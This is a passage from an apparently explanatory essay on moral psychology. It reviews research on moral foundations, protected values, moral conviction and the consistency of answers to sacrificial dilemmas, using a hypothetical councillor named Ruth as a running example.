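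In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) looked for the grouping of questions that best fits people's answers, using five studies with 11,496 participants. None of the groupings earlier researchers had proposed fitted adequately. Care and fairness stayed the same, but the three binding foundations became five, with loyalty split into loyalty to one's clan and loyalty to one's country. Their model also included broader individualizing and binding factors, and a general factor that may partly reflect the habit of agreeing. In a case like Ruth's, willingness to report a colleague may be related to her feelings about close groups, and a loyalty score that mixes these with her feelings about her country would be a poor guide to it.

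Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since revised the questionnaire, using data from 25 populations, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. The new version, the MFQ-2, replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Someone who wants everyone to receive the same pay and someone who wants pay to match effort could both have scored high on the old fairness scale, although they would disagree about most wage disputes. Atari and colleagues stress that equality and proportionality aren't two ends of one scale, since a person can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality. They found that the revised questionnaire predicted other measures better than the original did.

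The MFQ-2 has 36 questions, six for each of its six foundations. Musa and colleagues describe its reliability across several countries as strong, and they have registered a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. One of their analyses will check whether loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country again turn out to be distinct. They also group proportionality with the binding foundations, as earlier results with the MFQ-2 suggest. This puts proportionality and equality, which used to form the single foundation of fairness, in different groups.

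### Twenty issues

*Tracing the threads* (2012), by Koleva and colleagues, is the largest study of how the foundations relate to particular issues. It covered 24,739 participants in two studies and 20 issues from the American "culture war", including abortion, immigration and same-sex marriage. People's foundation scores predicted their judgments on these issues even after the researchers controlled for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics.

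So the foundations can help distinguish between people who look alike politically. Suppose two women of the same age are equally conservative and go to church equally often, but one cares much more about purity and the other about authority. Someone who knew only their politics and background would make the same guesses about both. Their foundation scores give a reason to expect the first woman to be stricter about, say, pornography. The foundations could also explain combinations of opinions that seem inconsistent. Opposing abortion while supporting the death penalty is puzzling if both opinions are supposed to follow from valuing life, but less so if the first depends partly on purity and the second partly on authority.

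Koleva and colleagues found that purity was especially important. People who value it tend to judge casual sex and pornography more harshly, whatever their politics. In *The sanctity of life*, Lockhart, Lee and colleagues (2022) explore whether purity also underlies attitudes to abortion and euthanasia, since arguments about both often concern the sanctity of life. If it does, views on the two issues should be correlated partly for this reason, even though the people affected are very different.

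However, some of the questions are about nearly the same issues as the opinions they predict. The purity section of the MFQ asks whether chastity is an important virtue and whether God would approve of an action. One of the care statements is that it can never be right to kill a human being, which is almost an opinion about euthanasia and capital punishment. A correlation between valuing chastity and condemning casual sex is therefore weak evidence that moral preferences carry over between domains. It would be stronger evidence if purity scores predicted opinions about something like pollution or genetically modified food, because the questionnaire has no similar questions.

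The sample is also large enough to detect very weak effects. Among 24,739 people, a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, but it would raise the accuracy of guessing which side of the median someone is on only from 50% to 51%. So "over and above ideology" could describe a large improvement in prediction on one issue and a negligible one on another. The correlations with general conservatism in Haidt's table, which reach 0.55, don't measure this extra contribution because they include the part that ideology already explains.

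A different way of measuring the foundations suggests that the extra contribution isn't just a product of the rating scales. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, made people choose between foundations, so that nobody could score high on everything. People's choices reflected their MFQ scores and explained variation in political orientation that other measures didn't. But political orientation summarizes many opinions, and is easier to predict than an opinion on one issue.

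### Two values for every area of policy

Political scientists have often used a separate set of values to explain opinions in each area of policy. In this view, beliefs about equality, self-reliance and limited government shape opinions on welfare, while beliefs about patriotism and the morality of war shape opinions on foreign policy. Goren, Schoen and colleagues (2016), in *A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion*, count at least twenty such values across economic, cultural and foreign policy. They find such a large number odd, because values are supposed to make politics manageable for people who don't think about it much. They also point out that some of these values are very close to the opinions they are meant to explain. For example, it isn't surprising that people who believe in limited government oppose a government guarantee of jobs.

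Goren and colleagues propose that two of Schwartz's broad groups of values are enough. Self-transcendence combines universalism and benevolence, and conservation combines security, conformity and tradition. They measured these values without mentioning government, by asking respondents how similar they were to the people in a set of short descriptions. One description was of someone who wants everyone, even strangers, to be treated justly. They used an online survey of 1,200 Americans in 2011 and a separate national survey in 2012, and took account of party identification, race, sex, age, education and income.

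The table shows how many points more conservative, on a 100-point scale, someone at the 95th percentile of each value is predicted to be than someone at the 5th. A negative number means the person at the 95th percentile is predicted to be more liberal.

| | Self-transcendence, 2011 | Self-transcendence, 2012 | Conservation, 2011 | Conservation, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling oneself conservative | -16 | -9 | +23 | +21 |
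| Economic issues | -20 | -10 | +9 | -1 |
| Race and immigration | -14 | -8 | +24 | +16 |
| Cultural issues | -19 | +2 | +37 | +26 |
| Civil liberties | not asked | -10 | not asked | +30 |
| Use of military power | -17 | -14 | +16 | +22 |
| Acting without the UN | -17 | not asked | +14 | not asked |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the -1 and the +2. Schwartz's other two groups of values, which concern personal success and independence, had little effect. The results also broadly held for people without a college degree, so they don't depend on a small group with carefully worked-out political philosophies.

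This is good evidence that some values matter in many areas of policy. But opinions in one area may still be a poor guide to opinions in another, because the same value can matter much more in one than in the other. In 2011, for example, conservation had four times as large an effect on opinions about cultural issues as on opinions about economic ones.

We can estimate how strong a link between economic and cultural opinions the two values produce. Goren and colleagues also report the effects in standardised units. In 2011, these were -0.28 for self-transcendence and 0.11 for conservation on economic issues, and -0.22 and 0.39 on cultural issues. If the two values are uncorrelated, the correlation they create is

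(-0.28 × -0.22) + (0.11 × 0.39) ≈ 0.10

With a correlation of 0.10, someone above the median in economic conservatism has a 53% chance of also being above the median in cultural conservatism. In the 2012 figures, the correlation is about zero. Values may contribute more than this, because people may choose a party that suits their values and then adopt its positions, and controlling for party removes that part of the effect. But if so, the opinions are connected partly because people adopt their party's positions.

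The older view could also be partly right. Broad values may shape people's more specific beliefs about welfare or war, which then shape their opinions on particular policies. Ruth's views on limited government would predict her opinion on a new tax better than her views on tradition would. On a topic where she had no specific beliefs yet, her broad values might be the only basis for a prediction.

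### Economic and cultural opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. He found much less constraint among ordinary American voters than among candidates for Congress. He thought most people learn which opinions belong together from political leaders and activists, and that many voters don't follow politics closely enough to learn this.

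Part of that difference could come from noise, if voters' answers were less reliable than candidates'. Converse argued that many voters give unreliable answers because they have no real opinion on the issue. In that case, correcting for the noise would be misleading, since there would be no stable opinion to recover.

In 2019, Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto compared surveys from 99 countries and found that cultural conservatism went with left-wing economic views more often than with right-wing ones. They describe the usual pattern as a contrast between people who want both cultural and economic protection and people who want freedom in both areas. Americans now tend to see opposition to abortion and support for low taxes as parts of the same conservative outlook. That combination of cultural and economic views tended to be more common among people who were engaged in politics,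 particularly in more developed countries.

So if we learn that someone opposes abortion, we may need to know which country they live in before we can say whether that makes them more likely or less likely to support welfare. Cultural and economic conservatism are therefore unlikely to be two expressions of a single moral trait that works the same way everywhere.

Values could still play a role, since the same value can support different policies in different places. Goren and colleagues expected conservation to make Americans favour small government because American culture disapproves of idleness and dependency. In a country where the welfare state is long established, people who value security and tradition might want to protect the welfare state. The American evidence is mixed, as conservation was associated with economic conservatism in the 2011 survey but not in the 2012 one.

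### Does morality shape politics, or the other way round?

Moral foundations theorists think political disagreements arise largely from differences in people's moral intuitions. If they are right, a person's moral foundations should be fairly stable, and changes in them should lead to changes in political views. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested this in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017) by surveying Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They found that people's foundation scores varied a lot over time, and that these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. They also found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

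Haidt replied that Smith and colleagues hadn't measured the foundations well enough to draw any conclusions. The first survey used the two-question scales in the table above, with an average reliability of 0.53, while the measure of ideology had 23 questions. Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-question versions. But the longer versions included the same two questions, and Haidt got a correlation of 0.74 by doing the same with columns of random digits.

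Haidt also disagreed about what the theory predicts. Someone may become a little more compassionate after travelling in a poor country without starting to call themselves a liberal, because political labels are social identities that people are slow to give up. That seems reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory would then be compatible with the results whether or not small changes in morality were found to affect ideology.

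Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, used better data. According to Penn State, they had more than a thousand participants from the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from an online work platform, all of whom answered questions about both morality and politics more than once. Ideology predicted moral foundations two or three times better than moral foundations predicted ideology, and political attitudes were more stable than moral foundations.

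Measurement error can make ideology seem to influence moral foundations more than the reverse, even when neither influences the other. Suppose that nobody's morality or ideology changes during a study, and that the two have a true correlation of 0.6. The ideology measure has a reliability of 0.90, and the foundation measure has a reliability of 0.74, the average for the six-question scales in Haidt's data. If a researcher uses both earlier scores to predict each later score, the standardised coefficient is 0.17 for earlier ideology predicting later foundations, but only 0.06 for earlier foundations predicting later ideology. Ideology would therefore seem almost three times as influential.

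This happens because the earlier foundation score is a noisy measure of a person's moral concerns, so their ideology adds information about those concerns. The earlier ideology score is already accurate, so the foundation scores add little to it. With the two-question scales, ideology's advantage would be almost fivefold.

However, noise may not explain the results. Hatemi and colleagues designed the later study partly to answer Haidt's objections, and they found no support for the idea that problems with the questionnaire explained the earlier findings. They reported consistent evidence that political attitudes are stable, but only "some evidence" that these attitudes predict moral foundations better than foundations predict attitudes.

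Even a perfectly measured study of adults would leave some possibilities open. A person's moral intuitions might shape their politics in adolescence and have no further effect, so studies starting at forty would miss that early influence. Something else could also influence both. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, which agrees with Hatemi and colleagues, cites evidence that people who see the world as dangerous endorse the binding foundations more. Perhaps a sense of threat makes some people both more conservative and more concerned with loyalty and authority.

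Experiments can test more directly whether moral concerns affect opinions. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* tested short arguments for nine moral positions. The arguments changed people's opinions when they appealed to moral foundations those people cared about. Liberals responded only to arguments about individualizing concerns, while conservatives also responded to arguments about binding concerns. The average change was about five points, which the researchers call small relative to the scale. The results suggest that moral concerns affect opinions on particular issues, at least when someone points out the connection, but they don't show how people acquired those concerns.

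Political identity can also affect how people answer the general questions. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* found in an experiment that this effect depends on which group the questions are about. Liberals and conservatives may therefore differ less in how much they value, say, loyalty in general than in whom they think deserves it. It seems more plausible to me that moral values and politics influence each other than that the influence runs in only one direction.

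### Party cues and moral principles

People could hold related opinions on several issues because they apply the same principle to each, or because they adopt the positions of a party they like. Either would let us predict one opinion from another, but the two explanations have different implications for new cases. If Ruth adopts her party's positions, her opinions should change when the party's do, and they shouldn't help us predict her view of a question that parties don't discuss.

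The differences between countries are the best evidence here that political parties influence which opinions go together. Opposition to abortion goes with support for low taxes in one country and with support for generous welfare in another. The same moral principles probably wouldn't produce both patterns unless politics or history had first linked the issues differently. Opinions are also more strongly connected among politically engaged people, which fits this explanation, though these people may just have thought more about what their principles imply.

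However, Goren and colleagues and Koleva and colleagues found that values and foundations still predict opinions after controlling for party or ideology. These controls are imperfect. Goren and colleagues measured party identification with one seven-point scale, and two people who choose the same point may differ in how closely they follow their party. A values questionnaire might pick up some of that difference. But the perceptions of vulnerability that Womick and colleagues studied were also correlated much more strongly than politics could explain, so party loyalty is probably not the only reason people's moral views are related.

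Of Ruth's three cases, party cues would help most with the factory, because parties disagree about environmental regulation. Her opinions on taxes or immigration might then help predict her choice there, even if she has no general principle that connects them to rivers. Parties rarely take positions on whether a kidney should go to the patient who has waited longer or whether to report a colleague for a small fraud. To predict those choices from her political opinions, we would have to rely on whatever broader values the opinions reveal. Goren and colleagues measured values directly, and even then the effects they found suggest that knowing such values would improve our guesses only slightly.

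## Values people refuse to trade, and moral conviction, issue by issue

Values surveys and moral questionnaires measure how much people care about something. But some people say there are things they wouldn't give up for any benefit. They may rate "looking after the environment" 5 out of 5, and so may people who would accept the loss of a forest for a large enough benefit. If refusing to trade is a general habit of mind, people who refuse on one issue should tend to refuse on others too.

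### What makes a value protected

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Other researchers call them sacred values, though they need not be religious. Researchers typically identify them by asking people whether an outcome, such as the extinction of a species, would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or unacceptable no matter how great the benefits were.

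Baron and Spranca think these values come from rules about what people may do, not from judging an outcome to be very bad. If so, people who refuse to trade should show other signs of following a rule. They should say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one (quantity insensitivity). They should care about their own part in the destruction, for example by refusing to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any trees. They should also see refusing as a moral obligation, feel angry at the thought of a trade, and tend to deny that anyone ever needs to make one. In five studies, each of these signs was associated with refusing to trade. But quantity insensitivity seems to depend on how researchers measure preferences. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* found it with one method but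 not another.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock puts more emphasis on the community. He defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with money is wrong. A taboo trade-off is a proposal to exchange such a value for an ordinary good. People who hear one tend to respond with outrage and with what Tetlock calls moral cleansing, acts that reaffirm their commitment to the value. If communities decide which trades are taboo, people from the same community will tend to protect the same things, and the things one person protects may have no common theme.

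Suppose waste from the factory in Ruth's case would wipe out a fish species found only in that river. Ruth now says the factory must close, however many jobs depend on it. On the council's roads committee, she votes against a £10 million junction that would prevent four deaths, because she thinks the council shouldn't pay more than £2 million for each death prevented. Her refusal to trade the fish for any number of jobs would not have predicted that she would limit spending to save human lives.

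Her two positions are compatible if she follows a rule against causing extinctions, but they make little sense as estimates of how bad the outcomes are. If a species is worth more than any sum of money, and preventing a road death is always worth £2 million, then saving one species of fish is worth more than preventing any number of road deaths. Ruth would probably let the fish die out to save a thousand people. If so, she refuses to trade the species for money or jobs but would trade it for enough lives, and we'd need to know what a trade offers before predicting that she will refuse it.

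### Do people who protect one value protect others?

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 52 people to imagine being the US president and to consider cuts to ten programmes, including famine relief, civil rights enforcement, the care of old paintings and a ban on fishing that kills dolphins painfully. Between 43% and 71% of people protected each programme. Six people protected all ten and four protected none. If protecting one programme were unrelated to protecting another, we would expect about 0.2 people in these two groups combined, rather than ten.

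Hammad Sheikh and colleagues (2012) covered a wider range of issues. They gave 334 Americans 31 pairs of opposing positions on topics ranging from belief in God and gun laws to Macs versus PCs. People chose a position from each pair and then said whether any amount of money would make them switch. On average they refused to switch on 22 of the 31, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

This spread makes it possible to estimate how strongly the refusals are correlated. If a share p of people refuse on each of k issues, and each pair of refusals correlates at r, the standard deviation (SD) of the number of refusals is given by

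SD² = k · p(1 - p) · (1 + (k - 1) · r)

If people refused to sell an average of 72% of 31 positions, and their refusals were unrelated, the number of refusals per person would have a standard deviation of about 2.5. A standard deviation of 7.2 requires an average correlation of about 0.24 between refusals. Someone who refuses to sell one position would then have a 79% chance of refusing to sell another, compared with 54% for someone who would sell the first. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that people are equally likely to refuse on every issue, which they aren't.

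A correlation of 0.24 means that about a quarter of the variation in refusals on a given issue comes from some people being more inclined to refuse in general. The other three quarters come from people's views on the particular issue and from noise. Some issues also draw more refusals than others. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 28% of 50 students said it was never acceptable to eat tuna if the boats kill many dolphins, while 90% said it was never acceptable for a company to dump its trash in a local river. Differences among the 13 situations in that experiment account for about 15% of the variance in the students' answers.

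Adding up many refusals gives a much stronger relationship. Sheikh and colleagues found that the number of religious positions people refused to sell correlated at 0.76 with the number of non-religious ones. This means a person has about a 77% chance of being on the same side of the median for both, slightly higher than the 73% for people who answer the same sacrificial dilemmas twice. But all the questions had the same format, so someone who finds it insulting or silly to be offered money for an opinion may refuse every time, even when the opinion is about computers.

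Real money should make such a habit more costly. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, had 43 adults choose between 62 pairs of positions and then held an auction. For each position, people could name a price between $1 and $100 or opt out. If a dice roll came out above their price, they sold the position and had to sign a document stating the opposite. On average, people put 59% of their positions up for sale, but individuals ranged from 8% to 100%. If each choice had been independent, nearly everyone would have been between about 46% and 71%. People were also more willing to sell for real money than they had said they would be when the money was hypothetical.

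People differ in how readily they sell their positions for real money, but perhaps not because some are more principled. Someone who sold every position may have thought that a signature in a laboratory meant nothing. The stakes were also small. The final payment was an average over all 62 items, so a single sale could add at most $1.61. Berns and colleagues argue that raising the $100 limit wouldn't have changed much, since few people asked for prices close to it. But a person who won't sign away their belief in God for $1.61 might still do it for a million dollars.

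Some evidence of a general tendency doesn't depend on people repeatedly answering "never." Baron and Leshner asked 63 people how much harm they would cause to prevent a greater harm of the same kind, such as how many species of fish they would let die out by opening a dam to save twenty others. People who treated more of the study's eight values as protected accepted less harm, with a correlation of -0.35. For a single issue, the correlation averaged only -0.18. I think this most likely means that some people are readier than others to refuse trades, but that the tendency is too weak to predict which trades they will refuse.

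### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people say "never" without thinking of cases where they would say "yes". A person might insist that no benefit could justify cutting down a rainforest, without considering a cure for malaria. When the researchers asked the 50 students for benefits that would justify what they had ruled out, the students came up with an example for 53% of their protected values but gave up only about 10% of those values as a result.

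The request had more effect in the experiment with 63 people. Some of them tried to think of counterexamples for half of the issues, and the share of those issues on which they held a protected value fell from 48% to 34%. On the other half, it went from 46% to 47%. So finding an exception to one protected value didn't make people reconsider the rest. It might have done so if all of them came from the same general belief that some things are beyond price. The instructions also said that people could possibly imagine such benefits if they tried, so they may have guessed what answer the researchers wanted.

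People reconsidered 51 protected values. For 20 of them, they described giving up some of a thing to save more of it, such as sacrificing one species to save several. They named a different kind of good for nine, and couldn't think of any exception for 18. This fits the idea that people often refuse to trade a value for some goods but will trade it for others.

People make more exceptions when the risk is small. Many people say they would never trade a life for money, but would cross a busy street to collect $1,000. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to decide, as government regulators, whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that could, for example, kill one in a million of the people who ate it or wipe out a wild plant. Some said that a given harm was unacceptable at any probability. The table shows how often they still approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

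| Chance of the harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with a protected value approved the wheat 43% of the time when the risk was tiny, though they had said they would accept no harm at all. They may have treated a chance of one in ten million as zero. But small risks add up when a policy applies to many decisions. A regulator who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a species in each of a thousand decisions has a 63% chance of losing at least one. In another experiment, both the probability and the amount of harm mattered, and the amount mattered about as much for protected values as for others.

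People are also willing to choose between two protected values. When Baron and Leshner made people's protected programmes compete, in 66% of cases people didn't think it would be immoral to cut either one. But people were about twice as likely to say that such choices can always be avoided when the values were protected as when they were ordinary (23% against 12%).

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", so it would be a mistake to treat Ruth's refusal as applying whatever the odds and the stakes. Taken literally, her refusal would require closing every factory that posed the slightest risk to any species, which she probably doesn't want. But it would also be a mistake to ignore it, since at every level of risk in the table, people with a protected value approved the wheat at most half as often as the others. Anyone acting for Ruth, including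 an AI system, would do better to find out what she refuses to trade, for what, and at what level of risk.

Other findings suggest that protected values are steadier than ordinary preferences. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, described environmental choices in terms of either what would be saved or what would be lost. The wording had a clear effect on people with few protected values, but none on people with strong ones. When 28 people from the auction study chose again 6 to 14 months later, they chose the same side 96% of the time on positions they had refused to sell, more often than on positions they had offered for sale. This shows that their positions were stable, but not that they would refuse to sell them again. Also, hardly anybody would reverse some of these positions, such as being unwilling to kill an innocent person.

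### How a preference becomes protected

People sometimes come to protect things that once seemed ordinary. Sheikh and colleagues give the example of salt, which Gandhi made a sacred value in his campaign against British rule. They propose that religious ritual can do this by setting an ordinary thing apart from other goods, and that the effect is stronger when people feel that another group threatens their own group.

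Among the 334 Americans, those who prayed and attended services more often refused to sell a larger number of their positions, but the correlation was only 0.10, so religiosity barely predicted how often someone refused. The correlation was about the same for positions that had nothing to do with religion. People who were more easily disgusted, a trait psychologists often link to the purity foundation, didn't refuse more often.

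In a second study, 56 people in New York considered 19 issues such as torture, gun ownership and stem cell research. Those who first answered questions about their religious practice protected an average of 15.9 issues, compared with 13.5 for those who answered them afterwards. If the reminder of religion caused this difference, a person's readiness to refuse depends partly on what they have just been thinking about. But the sample was small, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

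The evidence about threat comes from a study that followed 600 young Palestinians from 2006 to 2011. In 2011, researchers asked whether Palestinians should consider giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem, giving up the refugees' right of return, or recognising the Jewish people's right to Israel, if this would bring great benefits such as a peaceful state. Between 84% and 90% ruled out each concession however great the benefits. On East Jerusalem and the right of return, religious practice in the earlier years predicted refusal more strongly among people who had felt that Palestinians were in danger. The researchers didn't find this pattern for recognising the Jewish people's right to Israel.

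The study can't show that ritual or threat caused the refusals. But if threat does make people unwilling to compromise on the issues in dispute, someone who refuses to compromise on Jerusalem will probably also refuse on refugees, because both issues belong to the same conflict. We would still have little reason to expect that person to refuse to compromise on protecting a forest.

### Moral conviction

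A person can see an issue as a matter of right and wrong and still compromise on it. The psychologist Linda Skitka therefore studies moral conviction, a person's sense that their attitude rests on their basic beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers measure it with direct questions such as "To what extent is your position on this issue based on a moral principle?", usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very much" or "extremely".

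Researchers who study moral conviction ask about each issue separately because people disagree about which issues are moral. Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015), in *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, give the example of same-sex marriage, which one person may judge by a sense of right and wrong and another by the customs of their community. People also vary widely in how much moral conviction they report about abortion and taxes. One vegetarian may think producing meat is wrong, while another just dislikes the taste. Only the first one's reasons would lead us to expect an objection to leather or to testing cosmetics on rabbits.

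In *Varieties of Values*, Jung and Clifford (2024) compared moral conviction across 21 values in a survey of 863 Americans. Each person rated their agreement with six statements about different values, then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. Among people who endorsed a value, the average connection rating ranged from 2.92 for power to 4.25 for care. But the value being rated accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in individual ratings, so knowing which value a person holds does little to predict how moral it seems to them.

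The other nine tenths could come from people who moralise everything, from people who each moralise different things, or from noise. Jung and Clifford's statistical models allow for respondents who rate everything highly, but their article and its appendix don't report how much of the variance these respondents account for. In the *Online Appendix for "Varieties of Values"*, moral conviction correlates at only 0.39 with how strongly people support a value, so it isn't simply strong agreement.

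Andrew Luttrell and LaCount Togans (2021) found that attitudes last longer when people hold them with moral conviction. In five studies, 1,395 people gave their opinions on one or more of 19 topics, including alcohol, gun control, vegetarianism and same-sex marriage, and gave them again a few days to two months later. When two people with high moral conviction (one standard deviation above the average) differed by one point at first, they differed by an average of 0.85 points later. For people with low conviction (one standard deviation below), the figure was 0.73. In four of the five studies, the effect remained clear after controlling for other signs of a strong opinion, such as how certain people were.

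The effect varied between topics and seemed to reverse for a few, including coffee and recycling. It also appeared in a study where the average gap between answers was under five days. People seldom change their minds about gun control in that time, so part of the effect may come from less random answers rather than fewer real changes of mind. Either way, if Ruth sees pollution as a moral issue, her answer about the river should predict her answer next month somewhat better. It should also better predict her views on related issues, since it contains less noise.

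Luttrell and Togans also averaged each person's moral conviction across topics, to check whether people who moralise a lot just have more stable opinions. This average had no clear effect of its own, while conviction about a particular topic still predicted how stable the person's opinion on it was. So even if we knew that Ruth sees most issues as moral ones, we would still need to ask whether she sees the river that way to predict how stable her opinion on it is.

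## Moral dilemmas given repeatedly to the same people

Most questionnaire items are about general concerns or well-known public issues. Researchers can also present particular cases to the same people more than once, changing only the day, the circumstances, the kind of harm or the way of answering. Most of this research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Psychologists usually call the choice to sacrifice the one person "utilitarian".

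### The same case a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Participants rated each act from 1 (the person definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 meaning neither. The researchers renamed the characters in the second session so that people would be less likely to recognize the cases.

| Dilemma | Act that would save five people | Correlation between sessions | Crossed the midpoint |
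|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Making noises that draw a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% |
| Gas | Diverting poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 0.55 | 20% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railroad car | 0.72 | 10% |
| Transplant | Killing a patient for the organs | 0.61 | 8% |
| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard will free the rest | 0.66 | 16% |
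| Baby | Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the group | 0.74 | 12% |

On average, 14% of people crossed the midpoint of the scale, and another 11% moved onto or off it. Those who crossed moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so these weren't just small shifts around the midpoint.

The transplant case had the fewest crossings but the second-lowest correlation. Nearly everyone probably objected to killing the patient, so answers differed little between people, which would lower the correlation.

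The average correlation of 0.66 is also a rough upper limit on how strongly single answers in two different domains can correlate, even if one underlying view determines both. The limit is higher for averages of several answers. For instance, if answers to different dilemmas correlate at 0.3, each person's average over all six would correlate at about 0.86 between sessions.

Helzer and colleagues also got 0.66 when they retested 122 adults after at least eight days, but the two figures aren't equivalent because theirs compares each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, which should be steadier than a single rating. But yes-or-no answers may be a cruder measure, because someone who is almost undecided has to pick a side.

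Most people seem to be unsure about some particular dilemmas, and an unstable minority doesn't explain most of the changes in answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 46% of people never crossed the midpoint, close to the figure of about 41% expected if everyone had been equally likely to cross on a given dilemma. But people who had crossed on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of crossing on it again between the second and the third.

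If the changes came from reasoning, people who like to think things over should change their ratings more often. In the third session, which 241 people completed, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by measuring open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. None of these predicted whether people changed their ratings. Two weakly predicted whether ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, but in opposite directions. Tiredness, mood or other people's opinions could be responsible instead, though the study didn't measure them.

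Answers became somewhat steadier. The correlation between the second and third sessions was 0.74, which means a person had a 77% chance of being on the same side of the median both times, compared with 73% for the first two sessions. People may have settled on a view after seeing the cases twice, or they may have begun to remember their earlier answers.

### Circumstances that move the average

Small changes to a dilemma can have a large effect on how many people accept the sacrifice. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) describes an experiment in which diverting a train would save five people and kill one man. When the man's body was what stopped the train, 52% of people said diverting it was impermissible. When a heavy object stopped the train and the man died because he was standing in front of it, 38% did.

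If using the man's body increases everyone's objection by the same amount, only those who were close to undecided switch from yes to no, and the order of people from least to most opposed stays the same.

In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) gave 283 Americans four dilemmas in which sacrificing someone would save only strangers and four in which it would also save the participant. People accepted about 40% of the sacrifices in the first set and 50% in the second. But the two scores correlated at 0.69, so someone more willing than most to sacrifice a person for strangers had a 74% chance of also being more willing than most when their own life was at stake.

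Helzer and colleagues found the same pattern in 32 judgments across eight contexts. They think people have a lasting moral leaning and adjust how they apply it to suit the details of each case.

The correlation of 0.69 between sets of four dilemmas lets us estimate how much of the reported near-perfect consistency comes from averaging. If the context made no difference to the ranking, this correlation would imply one of about 0.36 between two single dilemmas and about 0.90 between two sets of sixteen. Even someone who knew 31 of a person's answers would then have only about a 70% chance of guessing which side of the median the next one would fall on.

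The ranking can also change if a context affects some people more than others. Bartels (2008) found that the effect of context depends on individual differences and on the values a situation involves. For instance, a description that emphasises the broken rule might strongly affect someone who cares about that rule but not someone who doesn't. Helzer and colleagues' results suggest that such differences are small compared with people's general leaning, at least when all the cases involve sacrificing someone to save others.

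### From lives to money and expense claims

In four studies with 809 participants in total, psychologists gave people traditional dilemmas about physical harm and one with the same structure that replaced the deaths with financial losses. In the pooled data, people's answers about physical harm predicted their answers about money. The link could be weak, however, since even a correlation of 0.07 would be statistically significant in a sample of that size.

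The same studies also measured primary psychopathy, which in ordinary people means being somewhat callous and selfish. People who scored higher on it were more willing to accept physical harm for a greater benefit, but not more willing to accept financial harm. The willingness to sacrifice one person for several therefore seems to have more than one source, and callousness may matter only when the harm is physical.

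In another study, Kahane and colleagues gave 194 Americans four dilemmas about killing someone at close quarters, and also asked them how acceptable six kinds of business misconduct were. In one of the six, an underpaid executive pads an expense account by about $3,000 a year, which is similar to Ruth's case of the colleague with false expenses.

People who accepted more of the killings, such as pushing a man off a bridge, were more lenient about misconduct such as padding expenses, with a correlation of 0.25. When Kahane and colleagues used ratings of how wrong the killings were, the correlation was 0.31. These correlations imply that someone more willing than most to push the man has a 58 to 60% chance of being more lenient than most about padded expenses. The link is weak, but the two topics have very little in common.

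Much of the link between accepting the killings and leniency about business probably comes from psychopathy, which Kahane and colleagues measured with statements such as "Success is based on survival of the fittest". Psychopathy correlated at 0.29 with accepting the killings and at 0.58 with leniency about business. If psychopathy were the only link, the two would correlate at about 0.17. After the researchers controlled for it, leniency about business still correlated weakly with the wrongness ratings (0.16), but not clearly with how many of the killings people accepted.

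Kahane and colleagues argue that people who really want the best outcome for everyone should judge the misconduct more harshly, since it benefits one person at others' expense. But they acknowledge that a utilitarian might also care less about conventional rules, including property rules. A better test is whether people who accept the sacrifices also care more about everyone's good.

The link may weaken further when one dilemma is imagined and the other is real. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had people decide whether to give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. The shock was fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict their choice, but did predict some of what they felt and thought about it.

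### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

Utilitarians think that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, so they tend to believe that people in rich countries should do much more for the poor elsewhere. If people who accept sacrificing some people to save more in dilemmas lean utilitarian, they should be more likely than others to share this belief.

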